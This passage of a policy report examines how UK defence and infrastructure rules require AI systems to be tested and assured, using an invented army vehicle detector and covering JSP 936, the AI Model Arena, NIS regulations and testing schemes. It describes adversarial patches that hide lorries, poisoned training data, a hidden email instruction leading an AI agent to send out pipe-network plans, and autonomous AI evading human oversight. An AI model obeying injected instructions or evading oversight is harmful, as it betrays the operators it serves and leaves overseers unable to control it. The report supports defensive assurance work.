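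Safety certification is closer to assurance in purpose, because it also assesses whether a system is acceptable for a stated use. Many safety standards assign each safety function an integrity level according to the harm its failure could cause, then prescribe precautions for that level. Adler and Klaes argue that this works badly for machine learning. At the highest level, the target is for a function to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Models for common classification tasks misclassify between one in ten and one in 1,000 inputs, so even the best fail at ten times the target rate. The prescribed precautions were also designed for software that people write line by line.

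The standards apply their target probabilities only to random hardware faults, so the targets do not cover a patch that an enemy has designed and fixed to every lorry. Adler and Klaes propose that developers use assurance cases to argue that their chosen precautions are enough for the particular system. This gives developers more freedom but makes more work for auditors, who have to judge an argument instead of checking a table.

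A compliance audit establishes whether an organisation has done what a rule requires. *Assurance and Sustainability* separates assurance, which is about whether a system will work and how its owner can be sure, from compliance, which is about satisfying other people. An auditor could correctly record that the detector's supplier had done the adversarial testing its contract required, even though the test showed that the detector finds only 52% of patched vehicles. Anderson says that independent evaluation schemes were supposed to expose risks like this but became a "liability shield", especially in the public sector and banking. He also reports that the US medical device regulator spent only about half a day of engineering effort on each device and did not get to handle it.

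The NCSC has tried to avoid this with a method called Principles Based Assurance. Duncan A explains in *Making Principles Based Assurance a reality* that assessors gather evidence that supports or rebuts each claim about a product. The result is a statement of risk, not a certificate that the product meets a standard. If the evidence does not fully support a claim, the statement lists the risks that the product has not been shown to manage, which users must then manage themselves.

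This is close to what the army unit needs, but a buyer still has to read the scope. The NCSC's testing of products' cyber resilience uses this method, and the NCSC says it does not try to assess how well a product performs its intended function. A camera with a built-in vehicle detector could do well in this testing without anybody checking whether it finds vehicles.

### When the same people do both

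Assurance and security engineering overlap more than the table at the start of this section shows. In Anderson's textbook, assurance is one of four parts of security engineering, along with policy, mechanisms and incentives. The framework from Kapusta and colleagues includes repairs within assurance. After each assessment, the developers choose improvements, make them, and check that they worked before anybody reviews the case. Providers often sell both services, as Advai does with its tests and guardrails.

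MOD policy also mixes assurance and security engineering. *JSP 936* calls for "continuous assurance of system security", which it explains as ensuring that a system is "continually monitored, hardened and improved". Monitoring can be part of either job, but hardening is engineering. The MOD's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, says that testing no longer has to be a separate gateway that equipment passes through once, and describes "a shift from testing performance to coaching it".

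The ministry has good practical reasons for this. It expects some systems to need updates within minutes or hours, so an outside assurer who took six weeks to report on each version would always be describing an old one. Separate reviews can also make developers repeat similar tests for the safety, security and legal teams. And engineers learn more from a tester who helps them throughout development than from one who only reports faults at the end.

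The difficulty with coaching is that the coach comes to share responsibility for the result. A tester who has spent three months helping to retrain the detector will tend to think first of the attacks they know it can now resist, and may be reluctant to report that the work achieved little. *Assurance and Sustainability* describes how the US aviation regulator let Boeing's engineers take over much of its work evaluating and certifying aircraft safety, and treats the 737 Max crashes as an example of regulatory failure.

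As an alternative to full separation, the unit could let one team help the engineers and keep back a second set of attacks that neither group has seen. Somebody outside the project would run these attacks before each important decision. For rapid updates, the unit could agree in advance that a new version may go into service after passing a fixed set of automatic tests, but that a person would have to reassess the system after any change to the camera, the threshold or the detector's purpose.

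Continuous monitoring can serve both security engineering and assurance if the engineer and the assurer both see the results. If only the engineer sees them, the monitoring is maintenance, even if the supplier calls it assurance. For example, if a detector's average confidence falls over a fortnight, the engineer may decide to retrain it. The assurer has to tell the commander that the assurance case may no longer hold, even if the engineer expects to fix the problem within days.

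*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into use. It adds that the MOD's requirements for monitoring and renewed assurance do not yet translate into concrete contract terms.

### Should testing or secure design come first?

A buyer with a limited budget must divide it between testing the AI with attacks and building the system safely. Kate, the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research, who is identified only by her first name, argued for safe design in an interview with Grant Powell for BCS. She said that test environments always differ from real operations and that it is "unrealistic to test every capability or vulnerability" of an AI system the way testers approach traditional software. In her view, designers should therefore assume that something will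 fail, by accident or through an attack, and make sure the damage stays contained. The article's summary describes testing for every eventuality as impossible, which is slightly stronger than her own wording.

Kate also said that the most effective defence is still "doing the basics well", such as installing security updates promptly. She said that most of the recent incidents people described as attacks on the AI supply chain were ordinary software compromises, and that better design could have prevented many of them. SEBoK's *System Security*, an entry in an online guide to systems engineering, quotes a warning from as early as 1972 that a system has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit.

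Bartlett (2024), in *Assuring AI in Security- and Safety-Critical Environments*, argues for testing AI systems because reviews of documents and settings "only tell half the story" when nobody fully understands how a neural network reaches its decisions. He says a traditional penetration test of the computers that host an AI system is also not enough. Testers, he argues, should imitate an enemy who wants to exploit the AI's own decisions in its particular use, and should repeat the exercise as attackers improve. Bartlett offers no figures, and he worked on cyber security at the defence company Leonardo, which sells such services.

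The NCSC's position is stronger for unforeseen failures. A test covers only the attacks that testers thought to try, whereas a limit on a chemical pump or on an agent's permissions also reduces the damage from attacks they didn't anticipate.

Bartlett is right that good design and basic hygiene do not remove the weaknesses of a learned model. A printed patch would hide a lorry from the detector however well the army unit protected its computers. No known training method reliably eliminates this weakness, so secure design has to mean a system that copes when the detector is fooled, and the designer needs to know how easily that happens. The unit's detector found 94% of vehicles, so before the test the unit had no obvious reason to buy a radar.

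Designs also contain assumptions that only an attack will expose. An engineer may believe that the radar and the detector fail for different reasons, that a filter will stop hostile text, or that staff can take over within ten minutes. Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose designers had presumably believed in them too. *Assurance and Sustainability* suggests asking, as a rough measure of assurance for a new product, whether capable, motivated people have attacked it enough, though it says that "enough" is hard to define.

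Assurance and security engineering overlap. According to Turner's *NCSC Shares Advice on How to Really Challenge Pen Testers*, the NCSC drew some of its design advice from penetration testers who work on industrial control systems. It asked them what slows them down, then recommended secure design, divided networks, and logging and monitoring. The UK government's voluntary code on AI security starts with secure design but also includes a principle on testing. The code calls for security testing of all models, applications and systems, and repeat evaluations of models after release, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025).

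Whether an operator should test or fix first depends on what it already knows. A water company whose pump controllers have gone years without a security update would learn little from paying somebody to attack its leak detector, because the company already knows an intruder has an easier way in. It should fix the controllers and limit what the AI can do to the pumps, then pay testers to attack those limits. The army unit's detector has no such obvious fault to fix first, so an early test attack on it is the quickest way to find out which weaknesses the rest of the system has to compensate for.

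## What must suppliers prove to the Ministry of Defence?

The main rules for AI in the armed forces are in JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry wrote these rules for its own staff, so they do not bind suppliers directly. However, the ministry team buying a system must follow them and usually needs the supplier's help to do so. It therefore sets contract terms and asks the supplier for evidence.

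The army unit in the invented example would have to follow them, since the MOD lists object detection in surveillance systems among the uses the directive covers. Public search engines and predictive text on phones are exempt. Common office tools are also exempt, but only where their output carries little risk.

### "Must", "should" and the room for exceptions

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory action, while "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as circumstances allow. The MOD accepts that some AI systems cannot meet every requirement, and it lets teams tailor even compulsory ones if they assess and manage the extra risk.

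The cover note describes the directive as in many respects "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. A team that falls short should understand the risk and plan how to comply. An AI system already in service may therefore not have met every "must".

The latest public version appears to be 1.1, from November 2024. The MOD promised to review the text at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

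Part 2 contains the guidance on how to comply. It is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, part of a website created with the MOD's research agency Dstl, and readers have to ask their MOD or Dstl contact for access. A firm new to defence can therefore read what the MOD wants, but may need to find a contact before it can read how to show compliance. Another page on the site, *The UK's AI Principles*, lists some starting questions for a project team, such as how the system might fail, who would suffer, how somebody could misuse it, and what would happen if nobody used it.

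### Performance inside and outside the tested conditions

Under JSP 936, tests must cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. The unit's detector has an ODD of daylight with at least 2 km of visibility, so one boundary is fog that reduces visibility to 2 km. An edge case might be a lorry half hidden by a bridge.

Teams must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the ODD. The detector does not have to find lorries at night, but it must fail without causing harm, for instance by detecting that the image is too dark and alerting the analyst that it has stopped working. It would not meet the requirement if it reported an empty road.

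If the unit buys a civilian product, such as a commercial drone with AI on board, it must also identify the "military delta", the differences between the conditions the makers designed for and those of military use. It must then test how far performance drops. Among these differences, the MOD emphasises the greater likelihood of hostile action.

The directive sets no pass mark. Teams must define performance targets for the intended conditions and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, so the unit still has to set the 85% figure. The supplier also does not have to explain why the detector missed a particular lorry. The MOD accepts that such explanations can be impossible with machine learning and relies on testing to judge the overall risk, which makes the quality of the tests more important.

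A team may also argue that the AI is no riskier than whatever it replaces. This argument works better for accidents than for attacks. Suppose analysts watching the video unaided find 88% of vehicles, with or without a printed patch on the roof, because the patch does not fool people. The retrained detector looks like an improvement because it finds 93% of ordinary vehicles, but it finds only 52% of patched ones. A supplier who compares the two only on ordinary vehicles omits the patched vehicles an enemy would choose to use.

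### Misleading inputs and poisoned data

Security analyses must cover conventional risks and the ways an adversary could interfere with the AI, including misleading inputs, such as adversarial patches, that cause wrong outputs. The analyses must also cover the data used in development, because poisoned data can cause unsafe behaviour in service. Staff must put suitable safeguards in place and should leave attackers as few routes as is reasonably practicable. They must report every remaining known vulnerability to the risk owner, the person accountable for the risk.

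However, JSP 936 does not mention red teaming, and it requires an analysis of these threats but not a test attack on the model. A supplier could list adversarial patches as a threat and describe a filter that ought to stop them, without ever printing a patch to test it. The duty to report *known* vulnerabilities also gives suppliers some reason not to search thoroughly for new ones.

The section on assurance is more demanding. Assurance must cover behaviour wherever the system may reasonably be expected to leave its ODD, and the MOD notes that in many defence uses an adversary may cause this. Teams must then consider carefully whether the system should "fail safe", for example by shutting down, or "fail operational", by continuing in a reduced form. A detector that shuts down whenever it sees something suspicious gives the enemy an easy way to blind the unit, while one that keeps running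 may wrongly report that the road is clear. A supplier probably could not justify either choice without testing the detector against some adversarial patches. The buying team would do well to specify an attack test in the contract, including the attacker's access and budget, rather than rely on the directive to produce one.

The MOD also forbids teams to adopt AI where the difficulty of assuring a system creates too much risk.

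### The supplier's competence, data and components

The MOD requires the same level of confidence in AI from suppliers as in AI it develops itself. Its teams must require suppliers to demonstrate their competence. For a safety-related model, suppliers must show that they have suitable people, processes and experience, and provide evidence for the safety argument. The MOD acknowledges that its teams may have to build extra assurance capability to make up for gaps in a supplier's evidence.

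Suppliers must document and assure the origin of all training and test data, including data that the MOD supplied. For the detector, the records would show who flew the drone, when and where, who drew the boxes around the vehicles, and any later changes. A contractor could still poison the data by mislabelling lorries on purpose, but the records would help an investigator find which pictures that contractor handled.

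The developer needs three separate sets of data:

- Training data teaches the model.
- Test data tells the developers when they have trained it enough.
- Verification data lets a separate team check the finished model.

Producing three separate data sets is a "must", but keeping them independent of each other is only a "should", as is collecting the verification data separately where possible. Consecutive frames from one drone flight are nearly identical. If a supplier splits them randomly across the three sets, the final check will include the same lorries and road that were in the detector's training data, and the score will partly measure memorisation.

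Most suppliers build on other people's software. The MOD requires them to argue convincingly that these components have not undermined confidence in the result, which is difficult when they cannot see how somebody else trained a model or maintained a code library. The malicious "torchtriton" package is an example of the risk.

A model developed with classified data must carry at least the same classification, which could add a good deal to a small firm's costs. If the unit provides secret footage for retraining, the supplier and any outside firm that tests the model need people and premises cleared to handle a secret model.

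### Who approves an AI system

Each use of AI must have an overall ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Ethical risk here includes robustness and security risks, because both fall under reliability, one of the MOD's five ethical principles. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The MOD's Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
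| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

Weapons and novel or contentious uses get closer scrutiny. The same detector could therefore face more scrutiny if the unit later used it to direct fire rather than warn troops.

The rating should reflect residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended, so claims about safeguards can strongly affect it. Suppose the detector alone would be a major risk because of the patch, but the radar lowers the rating to moderate. The Army can then approve the detector without going to a defence-wide committee, although the radar may never have been tested against an enemy trying to hide from it. A filter that worked against last year's attacks could lower the rating in the same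 way. Whoever sets the rating should ask how each safeguard performed against an attacker who knew about it.

Each major defence organisation also has a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who must ensure that its AI projects have suitable assurance. Organisations must send the Second Permanent Under Secretary a yearly statement of ethical assurance, supported by evidence that an auditor could check. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), 17 organisations had nominated a RAISO by October 2025, including the three armed services, the procurement agency and the nuclear weapons maker AWE.

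RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI systems. Project owners handle most risks themselves and escalate the more serious ones, and the RAISO makes sure that a route for escalation exists. A supplier should therefore expect to argue about test results with the project team and its technical advisers, and should not treat a RAISO's approval of the process as a technical endorsement of the detector.

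The MOD described its implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage", which fits what interviewees told Karner and colleagues about immature assurance in the forces. It also reported that governance was keeping pace with the amount of AI in use, but this finding deserves less weight because it relies on what the organisations said about themselves.

### What the Practitioner's Handbook adds

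In 2026 the Defence AI Centre published the *AI Practitioner's Handbook*, which turns the directive into templates, checklists and a map of who does what. Tom Whittaker writes in *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, that the handbook treats assurance as a cycle that continues throughout a system's life. Suppliers do not need their own RAISO, though many will have someone in a similar role who can deal with the MOD's.

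The most useful templates for a supplier are probably "cards", documents that teams update as the AI changes. A model card records what a model is for, how well it performs, and its risks and limitations. A data card describes the data, and a system card describes the risks and surroundings of the whole system the model works in.

The model card for the army unit's detector would report that the detector finds 52% of vehicles carrying a new patch. The system card would record that an analyst relies on the detector to warn troops, that a radar covers the same road, and that the unit has not tested what happens when both miss a lorry. Someone who read only the model card might reject a system that was safe enough as a whole, or reuse the model in a drone without a radar. Powell and Oswald propose a similar card for national security bodies, with entries on law, supply chain, performance, security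 and ethics.

A card's value depends on the tests behind it, and a supplier can fill in the whole template without having tried a single attack. The handbook's part on law, ethics and governance was also unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

### AI that affects how an aircraft flies

Aircraft have their own regulator within the MOD, the Military Aviation Authority. Its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025) is guidance and applies to AI that can influence an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The notice probably doesn't cover the unit's detector if it only marks vehicles for an analyst, but it would if the drone changed course to follow what the detector found.

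The authority holds that AI must reach the same level of assurance as any other technology in the same role. For early uses of machine learning, it recommends that developers train a model on large, high-quality datasets, then leave it fixed and use it only within a defined operational design domain. It also recommends designing the aircraft to depend less on the AI. For example, a conventionally written safety monitor could stop the drone from flying below a set height, whatever the model recommended.

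Systems that adjust their own behaviour in flight would be much harder to certify, at least until specialists better understand how to assure them. Self-adjusting safety functions on smaller drones that do not need full certification may require manual overrides or "kill switches". DASA's case study of Advai envisages a drone that retrains itself between flights. If the retrained model helped to steer the drone, this would be hard to reconcile with the advice to keep models fixed.

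For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a formal review item and agree with the authority how to assure the AI. The authority scrutinises smaller drones in proportion to the danger they pose to people, and encourages their makers to contact it early.

The Military Aviation Authority considers it infeasible to test AI in every foreseeable operating condition, and regards such tests as "no substitute" for careful development. A supplier therefore cannot make up for poor records of how it built the model by running more trials. The Authority's notice deals mainly with safety and doesn't cover an enemy trying to fool the model, although its footnotes list aviation security standards. A supplier of AI for a military drone therefore has to combine the notice with the security requirements of JSP 936.

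### The AI Model Arena

The MOD has also built the AI Model Arena to compare suppliers' models before it buys any. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it on 10 November 2025, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* reports that it went live in March 2026. The centre developed the Arena with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, following an earlier project in which the Royal Navy tested several suppliers' models side by side.

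The Arena scores models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, using requirements drawn from documents such as JSP 936. It can assess up to 100 models at once. Suppliers receive feedback they can use to improve their models. Procurement teams then examine the most promising models further, and the Defence AI Centre leaves more comprehensive testing until shortly before deployment.

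That later testing is essential, partly because the top score among many models tends to overstate that model's accuracy. Suppose 100 detectors would each find 85% of vehicles in the long run, and the Arena tests each on 500 vehicles. Chance alone would typically move a score up or down by about 1.6 percentage points. If the detectors' errors were unrelated, the highest score would be about 89%. A unit that relied on this score would expect the detector to find about four more vehicles in every hundred than it actually would. Repeated feedback may also teach suppliers to do well on the Arena's test cases in particular. Fresh test data would expose both effects.

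According to the announcement, the Arena will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. No supporting results appear to be public, and the prediction is hard to reconcile with the plan to do fuller tests later. A standard platform can compare models fairly by running the same attacks on each, but designing a new attack for one detector and the drone that carries it takes longer.

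The centre calls the Arena "vendor-neutral", but one of its developers, Advai, sells testing, guardrails and monitoring. Suppliers who score badly could therefore become Advai's customers. The scores may still be unbiased, but the MOD could publish how it checks them to reassure suppliers.

In September 2026, CSIS described the Arena as a working pilot. It lacked a permanent footing, a published plan that suppliers could prepare for, and a defined way to use its results in checks on systems already in service. Without that last link, a detector could change after it was tested and still have its old score on file.

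### What the detector's supplier would hand over

The table below lists the documents for suppliers of the invented detector. It draws on requirements in the directive, which has no single list for suppliers. A "must" here strictly applies to the MOD's team, which needs the supplier's evidence to comply.

| Evidence | For the vehicle detector | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Daylight, at least 2 km of visibility, and the camera and flying height used in the tests | Must |
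| Performance against a target | Target 85%; found 93% in clear daylight and 90% in fog at the 2 km limit | Must |
| Behaviour outside those conditions | A demonstration that it warns the analyst and stops reporting at night | Must |
| Security analysis and known weaknesses | Patches, poisoned pictures and stolen copies; found only 52% of vehicles with a new patch | Must |
| Origin of the data | A record for every picture, from the camera to the training set | Must |
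| Three separate sets of data | Different pictures for training, testing and verification | Must |
| Separately collected verification data | Pictures from different flights and, ideally, different roads | Should, where possible |
| Outside components | Reasons to trust the original YOLO model and the software libraries | Must |
| Competence | The team's experience with similar detectors, and how it checks its work | Must |
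| Proof that the testing was sufficient | The share of vehicle types, heights and weather that the tests covered | Should |
| Tests after each update | Checks for new abilities and for damage to old ones | Must |
| Access for the life of the system | Terms for using the data, algorithms and trained model | Should |

The supplier has to argue why its test evidence supports a claim about the version of the detector in service. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that test evidence comes from one version of a system, under particular conditions and with particular measures. Without a sound argument linking the evidence to the claim, the supplier's documents give only the appearance of assurance.

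If the supplier filmed the test vehicles with a better camera than the one on the unit's drone, the 93% was measured on the wrong equipment. JSP 936 requires the team to analyse such differences and deal with them, most simply by repeating part of the test with the drone's own camera. The supplier would also have to explain how it made the patches, because a weak attack on the detector would have produced a better figure than 52%.

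The unit does not have to buy the detector, even if the file is complete. The unit's case also depends on the radar, which the detector's supplier may know nothing about, so someone on the MOD's side has to combine the two suppliers' evidence.

### Critics of the rules and contracts

In June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined how the MOD could put the directive into practice in *AI Assurance in UK Defence*. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an AI-generated summary, they found eight areas of difficulty, including managing evidence, how people work with AI, and ethics. They also questioned how a team can tell when its evidence and argument are adequate. They consider the directive a sound foundation that still needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills.

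Cockburn and Farrow based these findings on a structured review of the directive's requirements. Such a review can show where the wording is hard to apply, but not how often it causes problems for projects.

CSIS also wants the Defence AI Centre to publish the minimum assurance that each of the five risk ratings requires, so that suppliers and testing firms know what to aim for. At present, two MOD teams could rate similar detectors as moderate risks and ask for quite different evidence.

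CSIS also criticises the MOD's contracts. The standard conditions on intellectual property were developed around patents, designs and technical documents, and CSIS argues that they do not cover training data or model weights, the numbers set during training. If the detector's supplier went bankrupt, the unit might keep a working copy of the detector but have no right to the pictures needed to retrain it against a new patch. CSIS proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of the data and weights, and that suppliers disclose the outside models and components they use. It also wants contracts to fund monitoring and retraining, and to specify which events trigger a decision to retrain.

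Under the directive, contract conditions only "should consider" access to data, algorithms and models, which is weaker than the "right of access" to weights and training data that CSIS refers to at one point. A team can therefore consider access and decide not to pay for it, which strengthens the case for standard clauses. However, CSIS argues from policy documents and gives no example of an MOD contract where a missing clause caused harm.

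CSIS also suggests a quicker approval route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions. The MOD could hardly keep up with an enemy without one. But an attacker would try to slip poisoned images into that fresh data, so the quicker route would still need checks on the data and a new round of test attacks.

Suppliers also set conditions on how their AI is used. Hogan Lovells uses a fictional case to show how disputes can arise when those conditions conflict with an operational need. Both sides would do better to settle the conditions before the unit depends on the system.

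The MOD does not appear to have replied publicly to either critique. It anticipated part of them in its cover note by admitting that tools and frameworks were unfinished. In October 2025 it said it would revise the policy as AI and its understanding of the technology developed. It also reported that its own teams and industry had welcomed the directive's flexibility.

Ministers have since put more emphasis on speed. In the UK Ministry of Defence's letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (10 June 2026), the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and senior military and civilian leaders told staff to adopt AI faster than Britain's adversaries. They promised a new strategic approach and work on the legal and ethical framework. They also said the ministry would explore ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task" with the AI Security Institute.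 If that works, it could relieve the shortage of testers, but the letter sets no date for it and does not mention the gaps in contracts.

The directive's stated reason for not setting detailed rules is that AI technologies and their uses vary too much. This is a good argument against a single pass mark, since a detector that finds 85% of lorries may be useful for warning troops but unacceptable for aiming a weapon. It is a weak reason to go without minimum standards for the evidence, though. The MOD could let the unit decide what detection rate is acceptable and still require that, for any system rated major or above, somebody independent of the supplier attacks it with full knowledge of its defences. Until it does, the unit has to know enough about adversarial testing to write that requirement into the contract itself.

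## What testing do infrastructure operators need, and who is approved to do it?

Operators of power, water and transport services have no equivalent of JSP 936. The law requires them to protect the computer systems their services depend on, and regulators check how well they do so. But as of December 2026, none of the main cyber security rules for these operators requires anyone to test the AI itself by attacking it, and the closest thing to such a requirement is a voluntary code.

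| Rule | Status | Must anyone attack the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Law | No. Operators must manage the risks to their systems and can choose how |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | No. Its main provisions concern who is regulated and what they report |
| Cyber Assessment Framework | What regulators expect | No. Operators need good reason to think their security works |
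| AI cyber security code and the ETSI standard based on it | Voluntary | Nearly. Operators must test before use, but the test need not be an attack |

### The law in force

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations are the UK's only cross-sector cyber security law. They cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital service providers, according to a government speaker in a parliamentary debate on the Bill (transcript published by Westminster Brief). Banks are excluded because they answer to financial regulators.

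The regulations apply only to operators above a certain size, which for drinking water means supplying at least 200,000 people. These operators must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems their essential service relies on. They must also tell their regulator within 72 hours about any incident that significantly affects the continuity of the service. The maximum fine is £17 million.

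The regulations do not mention AI, but their definition of an information system includes any device that processes data automatically under the control of a program. An AI model that helps run a water network is therefore covered, as is a pump controller. A model that only drafts letters to customers is probably not covered, because the water supply does not rely on it.

After an incident, a regulator could ask why an operator had connected a language model to its control room without testing it against prompt injection. Because this weakness is so well documented, the operator might struggle to defend its precautions as proportionate. But this argument rests on very general wording, and an operator could not use it to decide what to ask a tester to do.

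### What the Bill would change

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would amend the NIS Regulations. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law, with the two Houses of Parliament settling the final text. The Bill began in the previous session, and the government reintroduced it in the Commons in May 2026, according to UK Parliament. MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026) reported that the Commons sent it to the Lords on 17 June. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) gives 7 December as the date for the Lords to consider the Commons' changes.

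It would extend the regulations to data centres, managed service providers (firms that run other organisations' IT) and critical suppliers, according to the NCSC. Regulators would decide which suppliers are critical. The UK government has also promised secondary legislation on how operators must manage risks from their suppliers, for example through contract terms, security checks or continuity plans.

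These changes matter for AI because the operator now usually has the duty to manage the risk of a rented or adapted model, but may have little influence over a large AI company. If a regulator designated that company as a critical supplier, the company would have its own security duties.

*UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported that late amendments would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. Ministers could use that power to keep a hostile state's supplier out of the electricity network, but not to find out whether an attacker could fool a product from a trusted supplier.

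Operators would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. They would also have to report significant incidents that affect the security of their systems but don't interrupt the service. Suppose an instruction hidden in an email makes a water company's AI agent send out plans of the pipe network. The water supply isn't interrupted, so the company probably has no duty to report this under the present regulations, but it might under the Bill.

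Business Quarter adds that managed service providers, data centres and some digital service providers would have to notify customers of incidents that had probably harmed them. A water company might then learn sooner that an intruder had reached the servers hosting its model.

### Proposals on AI incidents and near misses

The government may go further. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release of 12 October, set out plans to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services. They were mostly promises to look into something:

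- The government would consider how operators could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.
- It would explore changes to the Bill and the wider rules to deal with "loss of control", in which an autonomous AI system evades human oversight.
- The NCSC and the AI Security Institute were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
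- Ministers would give details in the coming months of support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested their systems.

Ministers tabled an amendment on 19 October to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so operators do not yet have to report near misses.

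Such reports could be very useful, because there is no public record of attacks on British operators' AI and testers have to guess which attacks are likely. A report of an attack that nearly worked at one electricity company could become a test case for the others.

Near misses will be hard to define. An AI assistant in a control room might give a dozen wrong answers a week that engineers ignore, and a regulator would gain little from reading about all of them. A narrower definition, such as a wrong answer that almost led someone to change a valve setting, would cover only the cases that someone noticed. Companies may also not report near misses if they expect to be fined for them.

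### The Cyber Assessment Framework and its auditors

The NIS Regulations do not define what counts as proportionate, so most regulators use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) to judge it. The CAF describes the outcomes a secure organisation achieves in managing risk, protecting its systems, detecting attacks and limiting the damage. An assessor compares the organisation with a list of indicators and records how far it has achieved each outcome. The regulator decides which outcomes operators in its sector must achieve.

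Version 4.0 of the framework, from August 2025, covers AI more than earlier versions did. Under the framework, operators should also have good grounds for believing that their security measures work. Attacking the AI would be one way to get those grounds, but operators can choose the method.

Operators can assess themselves or use an outside auditor. Under the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Audit scheme, approved firms carry out independent audits against the CAF. When the scheme opened to buyers, UKAuthority reported that most of the approved firms were also on a government purchasing framework. The health department, NHS England and Northern Ireland's Department of Finance were the first public bodies to adopt the scheme for the organisations they oversee. The NCSC expected others to develop their own audit programmes.

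An auditor could accurately record that a company keeps a list of its AI systems, has assessed the risks of each and has a plan for switching them off, even if nobody has tested the AI by sending it a hostile email.

### The voluntary AI code and the ETSI standard

The UK government's voluntary code on AI security addresses AI systems directly, using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Even the requirements bind only organisations that have chosen to follow the code or signed a contract that includes it. Under the code, a company that puts an AI system into service is a "system operator". If it also adapts the model, for example by fine-tuning it on its own records, it is also a "developer" and has both sets of duties.

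The provisions most relevant to adversarial testing are these:

- Developers and operators shall design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures.
- Developers shall carry out security tests on whatever they release, and operators shall test a system before they deploy it, with the developer's support.
- Both should use independent security testers whose skills are relevant to the AI in question.
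- Developers should share their test findings with operators.
- Developers shall tell operators about any threat they cannot resolve.

Together these come close to requiring a test attack, because it is hard to know whether a system withstands attacks without trying some. But the code does not set the attacker's access or budget, or how often an attack may succeed. One operator could hire specialists for a month while another tries 20 hostile prompts copied from a website, and both could say they had tested their systems before deployment.

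The government intended the code to become an international standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) first published it as a technical specification and has since issued a European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. The standard is also voluntary. Its main advantage for a buyer is that a supplier that sells in several countries is more likely to accept a European standard in a contract than one government's code. A buyer still cannot tell from a supplier's claim to meet the standard how often attacks on the product succeed.

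### CBEST, the older scheme in finance

The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014 to find out how well important financial firms would cope with a realistic attack. The regulators select the firms, and each test is "intelligence-led", which means that it imitates attackers who might plausibly target that firm. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The bank and its regulators choose the services to test, such as payments. A small group inside the bank runs the exercise and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the network.
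2. A threat intelligence company studies who might attack the bank and how, and writes attack scenarios.
3. A testing company acts out the scenarios against the bank's live systems. The small group can stop the test if it threatens the service.
4. The bank, the testers and the regulators review what worked and whether the defenders noticed. The bank agrees a list of repairs, and its supervisors follow them up.

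A CBEST test has no pass mark. Because the bank's defenders aren't told about the test, the bank learns how they behave on an ordinary day, and supervision makes the report harder for managers to ignore. However, the test takes months, and attacking live systems always carries some risk of disruption.

A CBEST scenario could target a bank's fraud model, for instance if the intelligence suggested that criminals would try to corrupt its training data. But CBEST tests the security of important services, so testers who get into the payment system by another route may not test the fraud model.

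### The NCSC's Cyber Adversary Simulation scheme

The NCSC now has a comparable scheme for other sectors. According to Rowe's *Cyber Resilience Test, Simulation schemes*, the NCSC said at its May 2025 conference in Manchester that it planned to launch Cyber Adversary Simulation (CyAS) early that summer. The announcement came on 11 November 2026, eight days after the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure by 2028.

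The NCSC assesses each provider against an NCSC standard for technical skill and method (Chapman, 2026, *NCSC launches new CyAS scheme to bolster UK cyber resilience*). ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme Standards* (2026), a machine-written summary, lists four documents covering the company, its technical work, its reports and the competence of individual testers. Providers' senior managers must formally commit to the standards, and providers may subcontract work only to other scheme members.

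If the summary is right about the limit on subcontracting, a firm that is good at breaking into networks but has no AI specialists could not bring in an AI testing company for part of a CyAS job unless that company had also joined.

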